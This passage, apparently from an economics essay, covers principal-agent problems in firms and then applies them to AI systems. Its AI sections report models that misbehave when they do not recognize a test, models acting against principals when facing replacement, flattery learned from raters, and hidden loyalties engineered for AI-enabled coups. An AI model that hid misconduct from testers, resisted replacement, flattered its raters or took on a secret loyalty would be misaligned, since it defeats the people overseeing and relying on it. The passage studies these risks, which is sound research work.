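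The role of courts has much less direct support. The vizier model predicts that a principal can employ abler people if someone else will punish a traitor after her fall, but none of these studies compares similar appointments under strong and weak courts. The British reform of 1930 comes closest to a test, but it restrained the minister who appointed the governors rather than the governors themselves. Once he could no longer hand out posts freely, his friends stopped performing worse than other governors. In Argentina, the secret police had great autonomy, and superiors could not easily check or punish what its officers did. Such a regime has to rely more on its agents' own motives, which makes officers with no other prospects more attractive.

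It also matters whether an agent can use his ability elsewhere. Argentina's best graduates could expect good careers without joining the secret police, while the worst graduates often faced discharge. By contrast, the career managers in Lewis's study were good at their jobs largely because they knew their own agencies, and that knowledge would be worth little to a president's rival outside government. An able manager like this may work slowly for a president he dislikes, but he cannot replace her. A Chinese politician with friends throughout the army is more dangerous, because he can take those friendships to another leader or use them to seek the top post himself.

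## Managers, owners and their deputies

Companies should find it easier than dictators do to employ able people. A court can punish a dishonest manager even after someone else has taken charge of the company, and in the vizier model that makes able agents much safer to employ. Yet many founders choose their own children over skilled outsiders, and some managers hire people less able than themselves.

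Courts don't remove the problem, because they can act only on what someone can prove. A manager who sells the company's goods cheaply to a cousin's firm may be stealing, or he may have misjudged the market, so an owner may still fear that an able manager will steal from her. Courts also rarely ask whether a manager hired the best applicant. A salaried manager may fear that an able subordinate will take his job, and anyone who makes appointments may want to favour a friend or relative. A manager who acts on either of these motives is himself disloyal to the firm.

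### Founders, heirs and hired managers

*Family Firms* (Burkart, Panunzi and Shleifer, 2002) models a founder who is ready to stop managing her company. She chooses whether to appoint her heir or a professional who would run it better, and how many of her shares to sell. Whoever runs the company can divert part of its revenue to himself, up to a limit set by law. This includes theft, inflated salaries and deals with companies he owns. If she hires the professional, she can recover some of the money by monitoring him, but each further recovery costs her more than the last.

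Suppose revenue would be 100 under the professional and 60 under the heir, and the professional could earn 10 elsewhere. Recovering 20% of the revenue costs the founder 5, and recovering 40% costs her 20.

| Share of revenue the law lets a manager divert | Shares the founder keeps | Cost of monitoring | Professional's income | Founder's payoff with the professional | Founder's payoff with her heir |
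|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| 30% | 50% | 5 | 10 | 85 | 60 |
| 50% | 100% | 20 | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| 70% | 100% | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 |

If the law limits diversion to 10%, the professional takes only what he could have earned elsewhere. The diverted money replaces his salary, and the founder can sell all her shares and stop monitoring him. As the law gets weaker, she has to monitor him more, and once he can divert more than 60%, she prefers her heir, even though the heir brings in 40 less than the professional. Her payoff with the heir doesn't depend on the law, because whatever the heir diverts stays in the family.

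In the second row, the founder does best to sell half her shares even though she doesn't need the money. If she kept them all, she would gain from recovering everything the professional diverts, so he would expect to end up with nothing and would turn down the job unless she paid him a salary. With half the shares, she gets only half of what she recovers, so she monitors less and he is willing to take the job.

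The weaker the law, the more able an outside professional must be before the founder prefers him to her heir. He must bring in about 114 if a manager can divert 70%, and about 173 if there is no legal limit. Burkart and colleagues mention that in emerging markets, a family that badly needs a professional manager sometimes has him marry into the family.

The model assumes that every outsider takes as much as he safely can. A founder who knew an honest professional could hire him even under weak law, so the model probably overstates how often she should choose her heir. But the model fits the broad pattern of ownership. According to figures that Burkart and colleagues cite, 34% of large firms have no controlling shareholder in countries that protect shareholders well, compared with 16% in countries that don't. The two groups of countries also differ in many other ways.

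Research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors on large textile firms near Mumbai gives more direct evidence of the fear of theft. Owners let managers from outside the family decide very little, partly because they feared theft and the courts were too slow to rely on. The number of male relatives predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did. Productivity rose by 17% within a year in the plants that received free management consulting. But even a well-run firm could not easily expand and take business from its rivals if the owner had no brothers or sons left to run another plant.

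Fear of theft is a less convincing explanation for appointing heirs in countries with strong courts. Burkart and colleagues report Francisco Pérez-González's study of 162 chief executive successions in American family-controlled companies, 38% of which went to a relative. These relatives reached the post an average of nine years earlier than professional managers, and their companies' return on assets fell by 16% within two years.

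A founder might turn to a relative because the company is already in trouble, so a later fall in performance doesn't by itself show that the relative managed badly. In Denmark, Morten Bennedsen and his co-authors addressed this problem by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. Companies were more likely to stay under family management if that child was a boy, and the child's sex has no obvious connection with how well the business was doing. They estimated that appointing a family member reduced the operating return on assets by at least four percentage points.

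A founder in the United States or Denmark may simply want her child to run the company. The model leaves this motive out, and Burkart and colleagues say that including it would not change their results. But it does change how to interpret the lost profit. In the first row of the table, a founder who appoints her heir gives up 30. If she owns the whole company, she may think having her child run it is worth that much, in which case she is not accepting a weak manager to avoid a disloyal one.

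### Favours at the firm's expense

Managers who own no shares can favour their friends at someone else's expense. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, measured the extent of this favouritism on a British fruit farm. The pickers and managers were students from eight Eastern European countries who lived on the farm for the season. The researchers treated two people as connected if they shared a nationality, lived near each other or had arrived at about the same time.

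The farm paid pickers by weight. Each manager assigned rows to about twenty pickers and replaced their full crates. A manager could raise a friend's earnings by giving him rows with more fruit or replacing his crates first. A picker who spent five minutes of every hour waiting for a crate would lose about 8% of his output.

Pickers worked under different managers from day to day, so the researchers could compare each picker's productivity with and without a connected manager. While managers earned a fixed wage, a picker was 9.5% more productive on days with a connected manager, according to their 2006 draft. The researchers then had the farm add a bonus for managers that rose with their pickers' average productivity. After that, the advantage disappeared, and managers focused on the most able pickers, whether or not they were friends.

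The favours had been costing the farm money. Bandiera and colleagues found that more connections between managers and pickers lowered average productivity when managers earned fixed wages, but made no difference when they earned a bonus. The managers had apparently known all along who the best pickers were. Like the British admirals who shared in their captains' prize money, they acted on what they knew once a poor choice cost them money.

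This is one farm, and it could weigh each picker's output. Most firms have to rely on a supervisor's opinion instead, and Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, examine what happens when that opinion is biased. Their supervisor cares about his own pay and, to a degree η, about a worker's pay. η is positive if he likes the worker and negative if he doesn't. Each point on his rating raises the worker's pay by τ. The firm has its own rough estimate of the worker's performance, and it fines the supervisor ½λ times the square of the gap between his rating and that estimate. He therefore distorts the rating by

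b = ητ/λ

Suppose he values each pound of a friend's pay at 10 pence, a rating point is worth £100 to the friend, and λ is £5. He then adds 2 points to the friend's rating. If the firm raises the value of a point to £200 to motivate its workers, he adds 4.

Stronger rewards for good work thus make the ratings less accurate. This affects more than pay, because the firm also uses the ratings to assign jobs. Prendergast and Topel find that when favouritism is harmful, firms should give less weight to supervisors' opinions and more to facts that supervisors can't distort, such as length of service. In one survey they cite, only 14% of non-union firms based layoffs on productivity alone. A firm that lays people off by seniority will sometimes keep a less productive worker, but its supervisors can't use layoffs to protect their friends.

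Favouritism does not always hurt the firm overall. Supervisors enjoy having power over other people's pay, and some may accept a lower salary in return. Prendergast and Topel find that if the fine is set correctly and ratings don't affect who does which job, the firm need not weaken its incentives. A real personnel department would find it hard to set the fine correctly, because it would need to know how strongly its supervisors feel about the people they rate.

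The fine also gives the supervisor a reason to report what he thinks the firm already believes, because he loses money when his rating differs from the firm's own estimate. He marks down people who did better than the firm expects and marks up those who did worse. Prendergast and Topel's 1993 working version lists "yes men" among the drawbacks of monitoring supervisors directly.

### Yes men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that when a firm gives its employees an incentive to work, it can also give them a reason to agree with their boss. Suppose a director asks an analyst how many units of a new product will sell. She can't observe how much research he does, so a fixed salary gives him little reason to do any. But she has her own estimate, and she can pay him more when his forecast is close to it.

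If he had no idea what she thought, this would work quite well. Her opinion has some connection to the truth, so he could best predict it by finding out the truth. In practice he has probably heard her talk about the product, and he can then earn more by moving his forecast towards what he thinks she expects.

A small example shows why a stronger bonus can make this worse. Suppose his research points to sales of 60,000, and he believes she expects 100,000. He dislikes misreporting his evidence but wants the bonus, so he chooses a forecast *r*, in thousands, that minimizes

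(r − 60)² + k(r − 100)²

where *k* is the strength of the bonus. His forecast is (60 + 100*k*)/(1 + *k*). With no bonus he reports 60, with *k* at 1 he reports 80, and with *k* at 3 he reports 90.

If the director knows *k* and he has guessed her opinion correctly, she can work back from 90 to 60. But suppose he wrongly believes that she expects 110. With *k* at 3 he reports 97.5, and she works back to 90, which is 30 too high. With *k* at 1 he reports 85, and she works back to 70, which is 10 too high. Her error is *k* times his error about her opinion. A bigger bonus may get her better research, but past some point she learns less from his report.

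Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to avoid incentive pay to keep their workers honest. The pressure to conform also tends to centralize decisions. Delegation does better in Dessein's model, but the expert there already knows the answer and cares about the outcome. An analyst who doesn't care how well a product sells would have little reason to do the research if a director handed him the decision.

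When an analyst's forecasts match her own, the director may well mistake the agreement for loyalty. A loyal analyst would have reported 60 and risked the bonus. If she promotes people who agree with her, she will end up with deputies who are good at guessing her opinions, much as AI models can learn to flatter the people who rate their answers. *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, by Rusinowska and Vergopoulos, combines this behaviour with favouritism in one model, in which the worker echoes his manager's opinions and the manager slants her report on his performance.

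Better contracts may help resolve the conflict between effort and honesty. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz show that, in theory, a worker under an "integrity contract" will both make an effort and report truthfully. But many people agree with their boss in the hope of a promotion, and the boss usually decides on promotions without a contract that sets the criteria.

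Block (2001) argues in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* that yes men are really a problem of government, because companies that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Competition surely drives out some of these companies, but only if their rivals do better, and rivals that also can't observe their analysts' research have the same problem. The Indian textile firms suggest that poorly managed companies can survive for a long time.

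### Managers who fear able subordinates

The director could bypass a yes man by asking his subordinates. Friebel and Raith (2004), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, argue that this can lead a weak manager to hire worse people, because an able subordinate could show top management that she would do his job better.

In the model in their 2001 draft, top management keeps a manager if his project succeeds, unless it learns that his subordinate is better than he is. Suppose a weak manager's project succeeds 40% of the time with an able subordinate and 20% of the time with a weak one. If able subordinates have no way to reach top management, he keeps his job 40% of the time with an able one, so he wants to hire her. If there is a 75% chance that her evidence that she is better reaches top management, he keeps his job only 10% of the time with her, so he prefers the weak one.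 At a 50% chance, the two choices are equally good for him. A good manager doesn't face this problem, because an able subordinate has nothing to reveal about him.

Top management may learn very little from an open-door policy, because if every complaint gets through, weak managers will try to hire only people who have nothing to complain about. Friebel and Raith find that a strict chain of command, in which employees may speak only to their immediate superior, is better than complete openness when top management doesn't supervise hiring, openness has no other benefits, and the firm values future output no more than present output.

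The firm could also pay the manager to accept the risk of being replaced by an able subordinate. Suppose his job is worth 10 more to him than his next best job, and the firm promises him 10 if it replaces him after a successful project. If he hires an able subordinate, he now gets 10 whenever the project succeeds, either by keeping his job or by receiving the payment. Hiring her is therefore worth 4 to him on average, compared with 2 for hiring a weak one. The promise must not cover failed projects, because he would then have less reason to care whether the project succeeds.

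Some organizations have other ways to keep subordinates from threatening their superiors' jobs. Universities give senior professors tenure, which lets them recruit brilliant juniors without fearing for their own jobs. Others promote by seniority, or never promote anyone to their immediate superior's job. Each of these rules also protects some people who ought to be replaced.

Friebel and Raith's evidence is mostly indirect. They cite a 1997 survey of 305 firms in which only 9% had employees appraise their managers, and management writers who warn that managers may punish staff who go over their heads. That fits their argument, but firms might avoid such appraisals for other reasons, such as doubting that employees can judge a manager's work. A chain of command also makes it harder for employees to report a manager who is stealing. A company with valuable inventory and little supervision may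 do better to let employees bypass their managers, even if its weak managers hire weak people.

Even a boss whose job is safe may be wary of able staff. Frisell (2003), in *The breakdown of authority*, finds that superiors prefer subordinates of medium competence. Able subordinates provide better information, but they make the boss's judgment look worse by comparison.

Glazer (2002) warns in *Allies as rivals* that people who are good at winning business for the firm are also good at getting more of the firm's money for themselves. Suppose an owner with assets of 100 is bidding for a contract worth 80. An able deputy would raise her chance of winning by 15 percentage points, which is worth 12 to her, but he would also take 8% of her assets through perks and a larger budget, leaving her a net gain of 4. If her assets were 200, he would take 16, and she would lose 4 by hiring him.

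Glazer finds that employers hire better staff when the firm has fewer assets and when outside competition is stronger. In Dessein and Garicano's 2025 model, by contrast, a closer race favours the less able agent, because an able one might quit after a setback. Glazer also finds that both very able and not very able owners may prefer weak staff, whereas Gehlbach's more competent rulers could work with more competent deputies. These two results may not conflict, since Glazer's deputy is after the firm's money and Gehlbach's wants the ruler's job.

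### Who pays for a bad choice

Most of these cases depend on who loses when a deputy is incompetent and who loses when he is disloyal. Suppose an able deputy would add 50 to a division's profit but has a 10% chance of replacing the manager who hires him. The manager would lose 100 if replaced, so his expected loss is 10. He will hire the able deputy only if he receives more than 20% of the extra profit. The owner, who keeps the rest and doesn't much mind which of them runs the division, would want the able deputy even if she had to give the manager somewhat more than 20%.

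A manager can also be too tolerant of disloyalty. Suppose an able deputy is no threat to the manager's job, but would steal 60 from the company while adding 50 to its measured profit. The owner should turn him down. A manager whose bonus depends on measured profit would hire him, as long as nobody blamed the manager for the theft.

Many of the remedies work by making someone else bear one of these losses. Stronger courts make the thief bear the loss from theft, so the founder can hire outside her family. Under the farm's bonus, managers earned less if they neglected good pickers. Severance pay shifts the cost of replacing a weak manager to the firm, so he can risk hiring someone better than himself. A bonus like the farm's needs a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the boss's opinion, or it will encourage subordinates to agree with her.

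A company's owners may not all want the same kind of loyalty. In a second version of their model, Burkart and colleagues let the founder and the hired manager share whatever he diverts. Suppose he brings in 100, the law lets him divert 30, and the founder still owns half the shares. If she made him pay back 20 of the 30, as in the second row of the table, the small shareholders would receive 45. If she and the manager share the 30 instead, the small shareholders receive 35. The founder may consider such a manager perfectly loyal, but the small shareholders would be better off with one who refused to share the money with her.

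## How far an AI system resembles a human deputy

The manager who shared diverted money with the founder was loyal to her at the small shareholders' expense. An AI system can easily end up in his position, because several parties give it instructions. When someone asks an AI assistant to buy a camera, the user, the company that runs the assistant and the developer that trained the underlying model all have some say in what it does. The law limits what it may do, and training may have left it with aims that none of these parties intended.

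### To whom an AI system is loyal

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at one seller for $425 and at another for $450, and buys from the second because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within budget and may never learn that it was available for less. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty in agency law, which requires everything he does in that role to benefit the principal.

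A user can end up paying more than necessary even when nobody has taken a commission. In another of their examples, the agent passes over the cheapest seller because a more expensive one has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the developer trained into the model.

Developers often state whose instructions come first. Under OpenAI's February 2025 rules, as Riedl and Desai describe them, a model should obey the platform first, then the developer building a product on it, and then the user. A system that puts a company before its users is not disloyal to the company. Users don't expect a shop's own assistant to recommend a competitor, and the harm comes when they think the assistant is working for them.

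Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds growing but still limited evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. An agent can also fail its user without pursuing such interests, for example by passing on confidential information for marketing or for training new models. One remedy he suggests is to presume that an AI agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions serve the user. That would protect users who don't know about a conflict of interest, but reading the explanations would take up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

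### What a loyalty test measures

Huang and colleagues test whether AI agents protect their users from outsiders. In one set of cases, the agent negotiates or applies for something while holding facts that the other side could exploit. A second AI model plays the other side and tries to work out those facts from the conversation alone. Each fact has a weight from 1 to 3 for the harm its disclosure would do, and leakage is the weighted share of the facts that the second model works out.

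Suppose a tenant's agent knows the highest rent she would pay (weight 3), her moving deadline (weight 2) and her preferred floor (weight 1). If the landlord's side learns her maximum rent exactly, about a third of the information about her deadline and nothing about the floor, leakage is (3 + 2 × 0.33)/6, or 61%.

In the other cases, someone plants false or manipulative claims, such as invented endorsements, and the test checks whether the agent still makes the decision the user's own evidence supports. The researchers then trained three small open models on both tasks.

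| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Correct decisions before training | Correct decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | not trained | 88% | not trained |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | not trained | 84% | not trained |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 59% | 71% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 52% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 54% | 66% |

The paper's conclusion that general capability doesn't guarantee loyalty needs some qualification. Before the special training, the two large commercial models did better on both measures than any of the small ones, so ability and this kind of loyalty seem somewhat correlated. Training the smallest model on mathematics provides better evidence for the conclusion. One course of training made it better at mathematics but worse on both loyalty tasks, and another slightly improved its overall score in negotiations but made its decisions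 much worse.

Telling the models to think about loyalty roughly halved Llama's leakage, to 19%, but slightly raised Claude Opus 4.8's.

The special training rewarded usefulness minus half the leakage, so a fully useful reply that gives everything away scores 0.5 and a useless reply that reveals nothing scores 0. The researchers had to decide how much competence loyalty was worth, much as the prime minister does. The models became more useful and leaked less. Llama's usefulness rose from 58% to 63%, and more than four fifths of its reduction in leakage persisted against an opponent it had not met in training. The models also didn't seem to protect secrets by lying, since false or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, about as often as before.

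These results are weak evidence about an agent with aims of its own. A vizier who planned to betray his ruler could score very well, because he would keep her secrets from merchants and ignore false rumours until he changed sides. The trained models' remaining leaks look more like clumsiness than betrayal, such as supporting a legitimate request with a private fact that nobody had asked for. That fits Kolt's view that the problem with AI agents is often competence, whereas with human agents it is usually motivation.

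### Whether the theory of human agents applies

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on principals and agents gives no sign that smarter agents ruin their principals. He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who fears that people will gradually lose control to AI systems. According to Hanson, the research finds that agents are harder to manage when they can hide their actions, when results are noisy, when they are hard to replace and when they can coordinate with each other. It doesn't find that intelligence makes them harder to manage. Most of the models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the principal's losses in them are still modest.

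Hanson thinks it plausible that these losses grow in proportion to what the agent produces. For example, the principal gets 90 from an agent who produces 100 and keeps 10, and 900 from a much more capable agent who produces 1,000 and keeps 100. She is worse off with the more capable agent only if the agent's share grows fast enough to outweigh the extra output.

Hanson also asks us to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse with smarter ones. Edward V was twelve when he came to the English throne in 1483, and his uncle Richard, an experienced soldier and administrator who was supposed to protect him, took the crown within three months. A century earlier, John of Gaunt was the most powerful man in England while his nephew Richard II was a child, but he never took the crown. Both uncles were far more capable than the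 boys, so the difference in ability can't by itself explain why only one of them took the crown.

Critics of Hanson's argument reply that the models rarely include an agent who is cleverer than the principal, which is largely true. In the borrowing example, the expert knows more than the prime minister, but the prime minister reasons as well as the expert does and can work out how he will slant his advice.

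It is less clear that being outwitted would hurt her much. Suppose the expert wants to borrow 10 billion too much and she believes whatever he tells her. He names the figure he wants, she accepts it, and her loss is 0.01, the same as if she had delegated the decision. In this model, at least, a shrewd prime minister who discounts the expert's advice does worse, losing 0.0308, because the expert responds by telling her less.

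The principal's loss stays small because the agent's bias is small and he can only name a figure. The standard models assume that the principal knows which actions and situations are open to the agent, even if she can't see which action he takes. A very capable AI system might find an action its principal never considered and so never ruled out. Hanson's evidence that perfectly rational agents do modest harm comes mostly from models that exclude this possibility. We also can't use the theory to estimate how likely it is, because whoever writes the model has to list the possible actions first.

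The critics also call the models brittle, meaning that small changes in assumptions can reverse their conclusions. The models of rulers support this criticism, since they differ on whether danger should make a ruler prefer ability or loyalty. The vizier model is also an exception to Hanson's claim, because a more capable agent is harder to keep loyal in that model. But brittleness counts against confident predictions of disaster as much as against reassurance. A comment under Hanson's post dismisses such objections as "generic excuses" for ignoring a body of research. That seems fair when critics only point out that some assumption might be wrong, but less fair when they can name the assumption and explain why AI would violate it, as they can with reach.

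Another objection is that most of the models assume enforceable contracts. A company that buys an AI service can enforce its contract with the supplier, but it has no contract with the model, whose behaviour depends on training. It doesn't need one if training gives the model exactly the right aims. Otherwise, no court can penalise the model, although the company can still switch it off. The assumption therefore causes little trouble for ordinary business uses today, but would fail badly for a system that nobody could switch off.

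Agency theory also usually measures only the losses an agent causes the principal while employed. By that measure, a vizier who served honestly for twenty years would count as a good appointment even if he then used his saved wages to hire an army against his ruler. Even if Hanson is right that AI agents will take only modest sums, that doesn't settle what they could do with the money later.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that principal-agent theory applies when one AI system assigns tasks to others, because these arrangements meet the theory's two conditions. The supervising system lacks information, because each of the others works from material the supervisor hasn't seen and may reveal only part of its reasoning. The systems' goals can also conflict, since models in experiments have pursued aims that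 nobody gave them.

In one example of the economists' remedy, an employer who can't see how hard a gold miner works offers him a $100 bonus for finding gold. The bonus makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The economists' description of the problem seems to apply to AI better than this remedy does, because a model has no obvious use for money.

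### Where the comparison breaks down

Pay and punishment influence a human deputy because he cares about money and freedom. Kolt points out that AI agents don't value either by default, and that designing them to do so could backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

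The law can still penalize the people behind the software. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent who spends $150 when authorized to spend $100 owes the difference. An AI agent can't pay it, so a court would have to decide whether the user, the seller or the company that supplied the agent should pay instead. Making the supplier pay would give it a reason to build a more reliable product, even though the penalty would not deter the agent itself.

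Developers use training where an employer would use a bonus. A bonus leaves the worker's wishes unchanged and pays him to act against them, whereas training changes how the model tends to act. No payment would get a model with exactly the right aims to betray its principal. But training that rewards whatever impresses the people rating the model's answers can produce a yes man.

An able minister is a risk partly because the next ruler would hire him, so he has less to lose if the current one falls. An AI model has no career, so greater ability doesn't make it less loyal for this reason. But the model's supplier does have other options. It can sell the same model to the customer's rivals, raise the price or withdraw the service.

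Fear of dismissal gives a human deputy a reason to behave, but it may not work the same way on an AI system. Rauba and colleagues describe simulations in which models from several developers acted against their principals when their goals conflicted or when the models faced replacement. The prospect of replacement seems to have caused some of the misconduct.

In most ordinary jobs, a model is still much easier to replace than a minister. A company can often switch to another model within days, so it risks less by trying one it doesn't fully trust. But Kolt notes that stopping an AI agent can cause heavy losses in a high-stakes setting, and that a sufficiently capable one might resist. A replacement from the same supplier might also have the same defect.

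Copies of an AI model share the same defects, which is perhaps their biggest difference from human staff. Suppose a government needs 100 officials, and each candidate has a 1% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. On average, it will hire one disloyal official. If it instead uses 100 copies of a single AI model that has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the average is still one disloyal copy, but there is a 99% chance that none are disloyal and a 1% chance that they all are.

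If the damage grows with the square of the number of disloyal officials, because they can help each other, the expected damage is about 2 with human officials and 100 with copies of one AI model. Splitting the posts evenly between two unrelated models would reduce the latter to about 50. A government could ignore this difference if it had little to fear from coordinated disloyalty, but not if it was staffing an army.

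Using copies of one AI model also weakens the protection a ruler gets from having two advisers. In the earlier example based on Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, an adviser who needed a colleague to join in his treason demanded 20 instead of 10, because he couldn't be sure the colleague would join. Two copies that see the same evidence will probably do the same thing. If each can count on the other, the price falls back to 10. The same problem arises when developers use one AI system to monitor another, which they may have to do because people can't keep up with the speed and scale of AI agents' work.

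Copying makes AI systems easier to test. The prime minister would have needed about 1,500 years without a betrayal to be confident that a man's yearly chance of betrayal was below 0.2%. A developer could instead run 1,500 copies of a model for one year, which would be equally informative if betrayals happened at random. But this test would provide almost no evidence about a model that betrays its principal only in a situation that hasn't yet arisen, or only when it isn't being tested.

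A principal also chooses a human deputy from people whose characters are already formed, while an AI supplier can decide what its product will aim for. A seller that wanted 1,000 human shopping agents to favour it would have to corrupt each of them, and any of them might tell a customer. The company that runs an AI shopping agent can get the same result with one hidden instruction. If that instruction costs users $25 per purchase, as in the example with the two prices, a million purchases would cost them $25 million.

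### A model that recognizes a test

The vizier is dangerous because he knows when betrayal will succeed. The closest parallel in an AI system is the ability to tell a test from real use. A misaligned model with this ability might behave well during tests and badly in real use.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness affects behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning showed that they recognized a test, and more when it showed that they believed the situation was real. A model may therefore do well on a test partly because it knows it is being tested. Researchers detect this awareness from the reasoning a model writes out, so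 they could miss a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 2% of tests, its developers will see misconduct in 9.8% of all tests. If it recognizes 20.6%, they will see misconduct in 7.9%, which is still enough to alert them. If it recognizes 95%, they will see misconduct in only 0.5% and could easily conclude that the model is safe. A rise to 20.6% is therefore worrying mainly because the rate might keep rising.

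A model that can't distinguish tests from real use may behave well in both, just as the less able vizier turns down bribes because he can't tell whether the plot will succeed. Suppose misconduct in real use would advance a model's aims by 1, while misconduct in a test would set them back by 9 because its developers would retrain it. Behaving well serves those aims better whenever the chance of a test is above 10%. If developers could make one case in nine a test that looked exactly like real use, the model would have no reason to misbehave in any case. If it could identify the tests, adding more of them would not deter it from misbehaving in real use.

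The comparison with the vizier has limits. He weighs a bribe against a wage, while a model might behave differently in tests just because training taught it which answers suit test-like questions. The results would mislead its developers whether the model was calculating as the vizier does or following a trained habit, but only a model pursuing its own aims would look for the best moment to act on them.

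### Rulers who replace officials with machines

If AI systems could do the work of officials and soldiers, a ruler might no longer have to choose between ability and loyalty. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that highly advanced AI could be more capable than human experts and also loyal to a single person. Even dictators now depend on soldiers who obey orders and officials who run the state. A ruler who could use AI for both jobs would have much less to fear from a coup or a strike.

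The vizier model shows how attractive this would be. When the enemy had resources of 4, the ruler could expect a payoff of 15.30 with her best human vizier. An AI adviser that recognized every enemy, always warned her and cost nothing would raise that to 18.5. She should still prefer the AI adviser if there was some chance that it would instead remove her from power at once and leave her with nothing, as long as that chance was below about 17%.

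The ruler's subjects might judge the same risk very differently. Some of their protection comes from soldiers who refuse to fire on them and officials who won't carry out illegal orders. An AI system that is perfectly loyal to the ruler removes this protection, while one that puts the law first may disobey her. Leaders therefore have a reason to demand systems that are loyal to them personally. Forethought also expects pressure for systems that put the law first, especially in the military, but warns that a crisis could lead to systems being rushed into use before anyone has settled whether they should obey the law or the head of state when the two conflict.

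The ruler would also need to know that the machines were loyal to her. Forethought describes how the head of an AI project could secretly make its systems loyal to himself and have each generation build the same loyalty into the next, until some of them ran the army. Anyone skilled enough to build her a perfectly loyal machine could probably build one that only appeared loyal. Unless she could check her chief engineer's work without relying on him, she would have the same problem with him as with a vizier.

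Even a loyal engineer could fail to give AI systems the aims he intended. Forethought accepts that a coup using systems that only seemed aligned might succeed until those systems took power themselves. It thinks people are less likely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned systems. The danger is therefore greatest with a system whose misalignment stays hidden until it holds power.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators are especially vulnerable to this danger. In an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an AI system that learned to manipulate an American president could still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, it might need to control only one person. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to Harari's book, relates his argument to past rulers whose subordinates isolated and controlled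 them. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, a review of the book, reports his warning that a surveillance system powerful enough for total control could sometimes act against the autocrat it was built for.

A ruler who had replaced all her officials with copies of one AI system would have no other official to help her remove it. The Roman emperor Tiberius came close to this position after he withdrew to Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to control much of what reached him from Rome. He eventually brought Sejanus down, but he needed another officer, Macro, to take over the guard.

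Harari and Forethought disagree about how safe democracies are, since Forethought thinks AI could enable a coup even in an established one. Harari's argument depends on Congress, the courts and the states being able to act independently. They could lose some of that independence if they all relied on the same AI model, even if the constitution stayed the same. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A dictator also has a reason to want several suppliers, but would probably object to a limit on how much military AI one person can direct.

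## How much misalignment a principal should accept

No developer or customer can be certain that an AI system has exactly the aims they want, but they may still be better off using it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that people accept human agents whose aims differ from their own. Many investors would rather not pay a financial adviser's fees, but they keep the adviser because he invests better than they would. A principal has to weigh the agent's accuracy (how well its beliefs match the facts), its alignment (how closely its aims match hers) and its reach, and she may be unsure about all three.

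### The adviser and the box

In one example, Alice can open a box or leave it closed. The box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it closed is worth 0. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it if she decides alone.

An adviser can look into a different box first, which tells him one value that Alice's box doesn't hold. If he rules out −5, Alice's box is certainly worth opening. If he rules out 3, the remaining values average 1.5, so it is still worth opening. If he rules out 8, they average −1, so he should leave it closed.

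Now suppose the adviser doesn't share her aims. An open box is equally likely to be worth 4 more to him than to her, or 3 less.

| Who decides | When the box is opened | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | Always | 2.00 |
| Adviser who shares her aims | Unless he has ruled out 8 | 2.33 |
| Adviser who values opening 4 more | Always | 2.00 |
| Adviser who values opening 3 less | Only if he has ruled out −5 | 1.83 |
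| Adviser who is equally likely to be either of the last two | Depends on his aims | 1.92 |

The adviser's knowledge gains Alice 0.33, but his misalignment loses her 0.42, so she should decide for herself. A shift anywhere between −1.5 and 1 would do her no harm, because he would still make the choice she wanted in all three situations. If there were more than a 20% chance that he shared her aims, and he otherwise had one of the two shifts, she should let him decide.

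Herrmann and colleagues reach the same decision with a score that also rewards an agent for leaving a bad box closed and penalizes missing a good one. Lower scores are better. Alice gets −2.0 and the misaligned adviser gets about −0.92. The paper's sum for the adviser omits two of his good outcomes, and including them gives him −1.83, still worse than Alice's score.

The score is less reliable when the agent charges a fee. In another example from the paper, a box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225, and a cautious adviser charges 50. Without him, Alice would leave the box closed and get 0. The score favours the adviser, but the payoffs in the appendix average about −2, even though they include the fee only when he opens the box. On average, his decisions are worth about 23 to her and his fee costs her 25. The score in effect counts each of his good decisions twice, as a gain and as a mistake avoided,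 but counts the fee once, so a principal deciding whether to hire someone should compare payoffs instead.

### Every decision, or one kind of decision

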